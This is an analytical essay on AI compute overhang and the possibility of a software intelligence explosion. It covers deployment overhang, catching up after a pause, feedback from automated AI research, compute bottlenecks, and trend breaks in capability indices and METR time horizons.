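The size of the model cancels out of the formula for how many copies its training chips can run. With 10 trillion training tokens, a 100-day run and 13 tokens (about ten words) a second per copy, the formula gives about 270,000 copies. This is an overestimate, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also estimated that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years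 as training runs grew.

This workforce shrinks if models reason for longer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Ord considers a model that uses 100 times as much inference per task. The same chips can then do only 1% as many tasks, so 270,000 copies do the work of 2,700. Ord also thinks the first human-level systems could cost more than the people they would replace, which would give researchers and governments time to study them before they spread. Ryan Kidd made a similar point about the "deployment overhang", the surplus of chips that remains when a model takes far more computing power to train than to run.

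Improving a model through more pretraining would reduce the number of copies that can run much less than improving it through more inference. By Ord's rule of thumb, 25 times as much pretraining improves a model about as much as 100 times as much inference. That much pretraining would typically make the model five times larger, so a given set of chips could run a fifth as many copies, compared with a hundredth as many if each copy used the extra inference.

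The high cost of reasoning may not last, however. Eth and Davidson accept that even 10 million AI systems might at first do only as much work as a few thousand experts, if each had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. But they expect the cost to fall soon afterwards. At the 13-fold yearly fall in prices that Roodman and Bye found, costs would fall a hundredfold in 1.8 years. At the 75-fold rate they found for newly reached scores, this would take 13 months. Competition and cheaper chips account for part of that fall, though. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) puts the gain from better algorithms alone at about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold cut would take five years.

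Absorption also weakens the argument because, if the chips already run the previous model, the new copies replace old ones and AI labor increases only by the difference in quality. Bostrom's scenario is most dramatic when no workforce of nearly human-level AIs came before. The difference in quality could still matter a great deal. If the old model did 95% of a job and needed a person for the rest, a slightly better one might do the whole job, and its owner could then run thousands of copies without hiring thousands of supervisors.

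Developers can also use the extra inference during training, which has the opposite effect on the number of copies. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. At each step, the program searched through thousands of possible continuations to find a better move than its neural network would have chosen alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the result of the search, and repeated the process with the improved network. After 40 days, the network could play at roughly a professional's level without any search, and so with much less computation per move.

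If the training method used for Go also works for language models, a developer could turn slow, compute-heavy reasoning into a model that is easy to copy. Outsiders might see nothing until its release, so steady progress inside the company would look like a jump. Ord is unsure whether the method would work, because checking that each round of training has helped is easy in Go, which has a clear winner, but harder for business plans or scientific hypotheses.

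### Catching up after a pause

Suppose a government caps the size of training runs for five years and then removes the cap. Chips keep improving in the meantime, so developers can train much larger models as soon as the cap ends. Capability might then jump to the level it would have reached without the pause, leaving society no time to adapt to the stages in between.

Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang*, published by AI Impacts, lists the disputed premises. The leap happens only if developers can catch up, instead of resuming at their old pace. The cap must also end suddenly, or developers must find a way around it. A pause also interrupts the feedback loops in which better AI brings in revenue, investment, researchers and data that help build the next system. Even if there is a leap, it counts against a pause only to the extent that rapid progress after a delay is worse than steady progress.

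Stein-Perlman expects catch-up to be partial. A developer would do better on a training run of 10^28 operations if it had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier, so extra chips can't fully make up for skipped runs.

The history of other technologies gives little support to the idea that progress catches up after a pause. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside cause paused a steady trend and rapid growth then brought the technology back to it.

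The closest match was the land speed record, which hardly improved between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War diverted industry to other work, but it also produced the jet engine, which private buyers could not easily get until after 1958. Cars with jet engines then raised the record rapidly for two years, but it did not quite reach its old trend and soon stalled again. Optical cables and particle accelerators also show pauses followed by rapid growth, but those pauses had technical causes. For example, one generation of optical cable came late because it needed three improvements at once.

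Heninger suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom repeal a ban completely, and investors and researchers move to other fields while it lasts. If the banned technology was the main use for a component, the component also improves more slowly. This could easily happen with AI chips.

Commenters on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* at LessWrong offered counterexamples. One pointed to the treaties that limited warships between the world wars, and calculated that the US Navy's aircraft carriers, weighted by size, multiplied eightfold between the start of World War II and 1945. Heninger found that the available data on naval tonnage were unreliable, in places by a factor of ten. Another commenter noted that the United States would have built many ships in a war with Japan with or without the treaties. A reader who thought all of Heninger's examples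 looked like overhangs was told that Heninger had left out hundreds of graphs that looked nothing like one.

A commenter at AI Impacts raises a harder problem for the comparison. Progress in most technologies depends mainly on research into the technology itself, so there is no missed progress to catch up on after a pause in research. Progress in AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

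If companies can still sell access to existing models during the pause, they will keep buying chips and keep them busy. Little hardware would stand idle, but developers would have a large stock to move to training when the cap ended, though the share already in research would limit how much they could move. If the pause also stopped companies from selling AI services, chip makers would lose customers and the stock would grow more slowly. Absorption can therefore make catch-up more likely, because useful work pays for chips that developers can later redirect.

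Anthropic already has some of the capacity for larger training runs that a pause is supposed to create. It had enough chips for a far larger run than those behind most of its 2026 models, but it used the chips for other things. Developers might do the same after a pause, unless years without large runs had made a large run unusually valuable.

Some people argue for advancing AI as fast as possible, so that the smartest AIs always need a sizable share of the world's computing power and no single breakthrough could suddenly make it possible to run thousands of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think intelligence probably has thresholds, so an AI that occupies much of the world's hardware might be smart enough to find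 algorithms that let thousands of smarter AIs run on the same machines.

Full use of chips today offers limited protection against a sudden jump because absorption takes time. Customers have to find new tasks, and programmers have to redesign their software. If a breakthrough made AI a thousand times more efficient in a week, almost all the chips now in use would become spare capacity.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object that racing does nothing to solve the problem of making AI safe. They point out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, then rushed to build far more computing hardware. Building more hardware fits poorly with the aim of preventing a hardware overhang, though his conduct doesn't refute the argument.

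### Faster software on the same hardware

Eth and Davidson's main argument doesn't require any idle chips. They imagine AI systems that can do all the work of improving AI software. Better software lets the same chips do more research, and this research improves the software again. Meanwhile, the easiest improvements run out. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

They illustrate this with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two AIs need three months to write the next six papers, and four AIs then need 4.5 months to write the next 18. Progress slows even as the number of AIs grows. But if each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If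 this continued without limit, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

The condition for acceleration uses a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the cumulative amount of research doubles. Each doubling of software then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a month:

| r | Time for each doubling | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
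| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | About 30-fold growth in ten months, then slower growth |
| 1 | Same as the last | About 4,000-fold growth in a year |
| 2 | 29% shorter than the last | Unlimited growth within 3.4 months, in theory |

Physical limits would eventually stop the growth in the last row. The first row also matters, because even progress that is slowing could be very fast for several months.

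Eth and Davidson's best guess from historical data is that r is between 1 and 4, but they lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. Researchers made past improvements while their computing power was growing, and each new scale may have brought new easy discoveries.

#### What waste does to the feedback loop

A wasteful chatbot or coding agent does not by itself stop this process. Customers' unnecessary tokens occupy chips that a developer could have used for research, but the feedback depends on the chips already used for research. If a constant share of research tokens is also wasted, the process slows but does not stop. When that share is three quarters, each doubling takes four times as long as it would without waste, but with r above 1, each doubling still takes less time than the last.

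Waste can stop the acceleration only if it grows as software improves. Suppose that whenever efficiency rises by a factor of k, researchers' AI agents use k^a times as many tokens per task without getting better results. The condition for acceleration then changes from r > 1 to

r × (1 − a) > 1

With r at 1.5 and no added waste, each doubling takes 21% less time than the last. If a is 0.5, each doubling instead takes 12% longer than the last, because a fourfold efficiency gain also doubles the tokens used per task. An AI company has a strong reason to prevent this, since it pays for the wasted tokens. But if the extra tokens improve the research, they do not weaken the feedback in this way.

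#### The need for experiments

Sceptics reply that automated researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas. If each experiment needs a fixed number of chips, a thousandfold increase in AI researchers may only leave more experiments waiting to run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labor can replace computing power at AI companies. In their baseline model, labor was a good substitute. When they allowed for experiments that must grow with the largest models, labor and computing power became strong complements, so more labor alone would achieve little. The data were too limited to settle which model is right.

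Eth and Davidson answer that efficiency gains also mean experiments need less computing power. Researchers could run smaller tests and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. They could also catch bugs before a test starts and end it as soon as the result is clear. Long training runs pose a similar problem. If a run takes two months and training becomes 30 times more efficient, a developer could use part of the gain to finish the run three times faster and the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful model.

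Anthropic's experience suggests that computing power limits the gain. In an informal survey about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up less than twofold, partly because promising ideas need testing at scale. Quick answers to a survey are weak evidence of productivity, so both numbers could be too high.

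#### Is the feedback strong enough?

Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement that Eth and Davidson combine. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much useful work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, progress is eventually limited by how fast humans do the remaining tasks, while if only capability improves, the same amount of AI labor is spread over more tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs both to improve fast enough.

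Tadepalli divides the yearly growth in efficiency by the yearly growth in research labor, both in logarithms. The result is 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07, just above the threshold of 1, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. The corresponding figure for capability is 3.45. In simulations that vary all the inputs, both conditions hold in 49% of cases, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli does not treat 49% as the probability of an acceleration, since the inputs come from noisy historical data. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could lower the figure.

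Tadepalli estimates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than learning all the other inputs together. The measure counts only useful output, so an efficiency gain that developers lose to research overhead would not help meet the condition.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They calculate that a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself, and they roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% since coding agents arrived. They think the effect is growing, so the threshold could soon be within reach. But the estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and it would be too high if they spend some of the time saved on work that does little for research.

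### Unused abilities and overhead

The remaining argument is that a reserve already exists and needs only a trigger. Steve Newman describes the whole AI boom this way in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Before ChatGPT, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Vast amounts of text had been digitized, and most office work had moved to computers. When language models became useful, companies could draw on all of this at once. Newman compares this to the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because people already had computers, modems and telephone lines.

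By Newman's figures, the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. This growth released a lot of unused potential, but not in a sudden jump. It took more than four years, at roughly fivefold a year, because factories had to switch to new chips and companies had to build data centers.

Newman thinks this reserve is running out, as the 2026 chip shortage suggests. AI may soon take most of the world's memory chip production, leaving less capacity to convert to AI use. He expects new factories and better algorithms to keep progress going, and AI's contribution to its own development may offset some of the slowdown.

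Efficiency gains do not end the shortage, because customers move to better models, as they did on OpenRouter. Newman pays $400 a month for two AI subscriptions. He expects their current abilities to cost $20 a month a year from now, but thinks he will probably be spending more by then.

Removing overhead might free up capacity more suddenly, since it doesn't require new factories. But the gain happens only once. Perfect serving software might bring a 3.3-fold gain, but capacity for running agents has recently grown 4.6-fold a year, so that gain equals about nine months of ordinary growth. Developers would also install the improvements gradually, so removing this kind of overhead is unlikely to cause a large jump.

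Hidden abilities are harder to rule out, because using them a few times takes little hardware. If a developer handles 10 million similar tasks a day and uses 100,000 times the usual computing power on one of them, its total use rises by only 1%. If that task is an important scientific problem or a dangerous cyberattack, the effect could be sudden even in a month when every chip is busy. Ord notes that many ways of using more inference stop helping long before that point, though OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much as the company's smallest reasoning model.

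Absorption therefore does more to prevent a sudden spread of AI labor than a sudden achievement.

### Faster growth or a jump

Suppose a capability index has been rising 15 points a year. If it gains an extra 15 points in a week and then returns to its old rate, that is a jump. If it starts rising 30 points a year, it will be just as far above the old trend after a year, but people will have had a year to notice. Releasing a fixed reserve of unused capability should produce a jump, or a period of faster growth that ends when the reserve is gone. A feedback loop should make growth keep accelerating.

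Epoch AI tested its capabilities index for a change of this kind, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit was a break in April 2024, when the rate of improvement rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. But the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the break could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024.

The test could not have found a jump, because Epoch AI required the two trend lines to meet at the break. It also did not compare the lines with a curve that steepens gradually. The result is good evidence of faster growth, but it can't show whether growth changed at a particular moment or had been speeding up all along.

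The speed-up may also be narrower than a general index suggests. Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning tasks, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

METR measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to figures from METR's 2026 update that Tadepalli cites, the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 (3.6-fold growth a year), but every 131 days from 2023 onward (6.9-fold a year). *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the same update, puts the newest rate at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

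The post predicts that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of developers' computing budgets. While its share was small, developers could multiply the computing used for it many times over without buying many chips. If this explanation is right, the faster growth comes partly from room to expand reinforcement learning, which will run out. It had not run out by November 2026, when METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, again about tenfold a year.

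The best candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the trend of earlier Claude models on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. The size of the break depends on where the new trend starts. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if it starts at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it starts at Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two months before Mythos Preview. Because that period is so short, reaching the same score two months later would have halved the new rate.

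Whichever starting point is used, Anthropic seems to have made at least half a year's usual progress in about two months. There are several reasons to doubt that this is a new trend. The next model, Opus 4.7, returned to the earlier trend line, although it was from a smaller class of models. The writer Ramez Naam converted the Mythos score to the public version of the index and got a less impressive result, though his conversion may contain errors. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster growth would continue.

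The cause of the jump matters as much as its size. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI, but kept the details secret. Outside observers suspected a larger training run. If they were right, Anthropic got the jump by concentrating computing power on one model, and the jump would not be evidence of a feedback loop or a stock of idle chips.

### If computing power grows more slowly

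These trends all come from years in which developers' computing power grew rapidly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what would happen if that growth slowed. They assume that better algorithms come from experiments, and that the computing power available for experiments limits how fast researchers find them. A slowdown then hurts twice, by holding back both the size of training runs and the discovery of better methods. The result is a simple rule:

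future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

If the logarithm of computing power grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues apply this rule to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks 50% of the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years.

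A test of part of the forecasting model used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has several sizes built with the same methods. The time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute, but the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. The forecast started from a doubling time of seven months, which now looks too slow. With faster growth at the start, the milestones would come earlier, and more of them would come before the slowdown.

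The model assumes there will be no software-driven acceleration, so it can't be evidence against one. The dispute with Eth and Davidson is over whether better software can make up for a shortage of new chips. Tadepalli, citing Whitfill and colleagues, attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate while the growth of computing power halved, the horizon would grow 27% more slowly, not 50%. How close the slowdown is to 27% depends partly on whether developers use efficiency gains to run more experiments or to provide longer reasoning and serve more customers.
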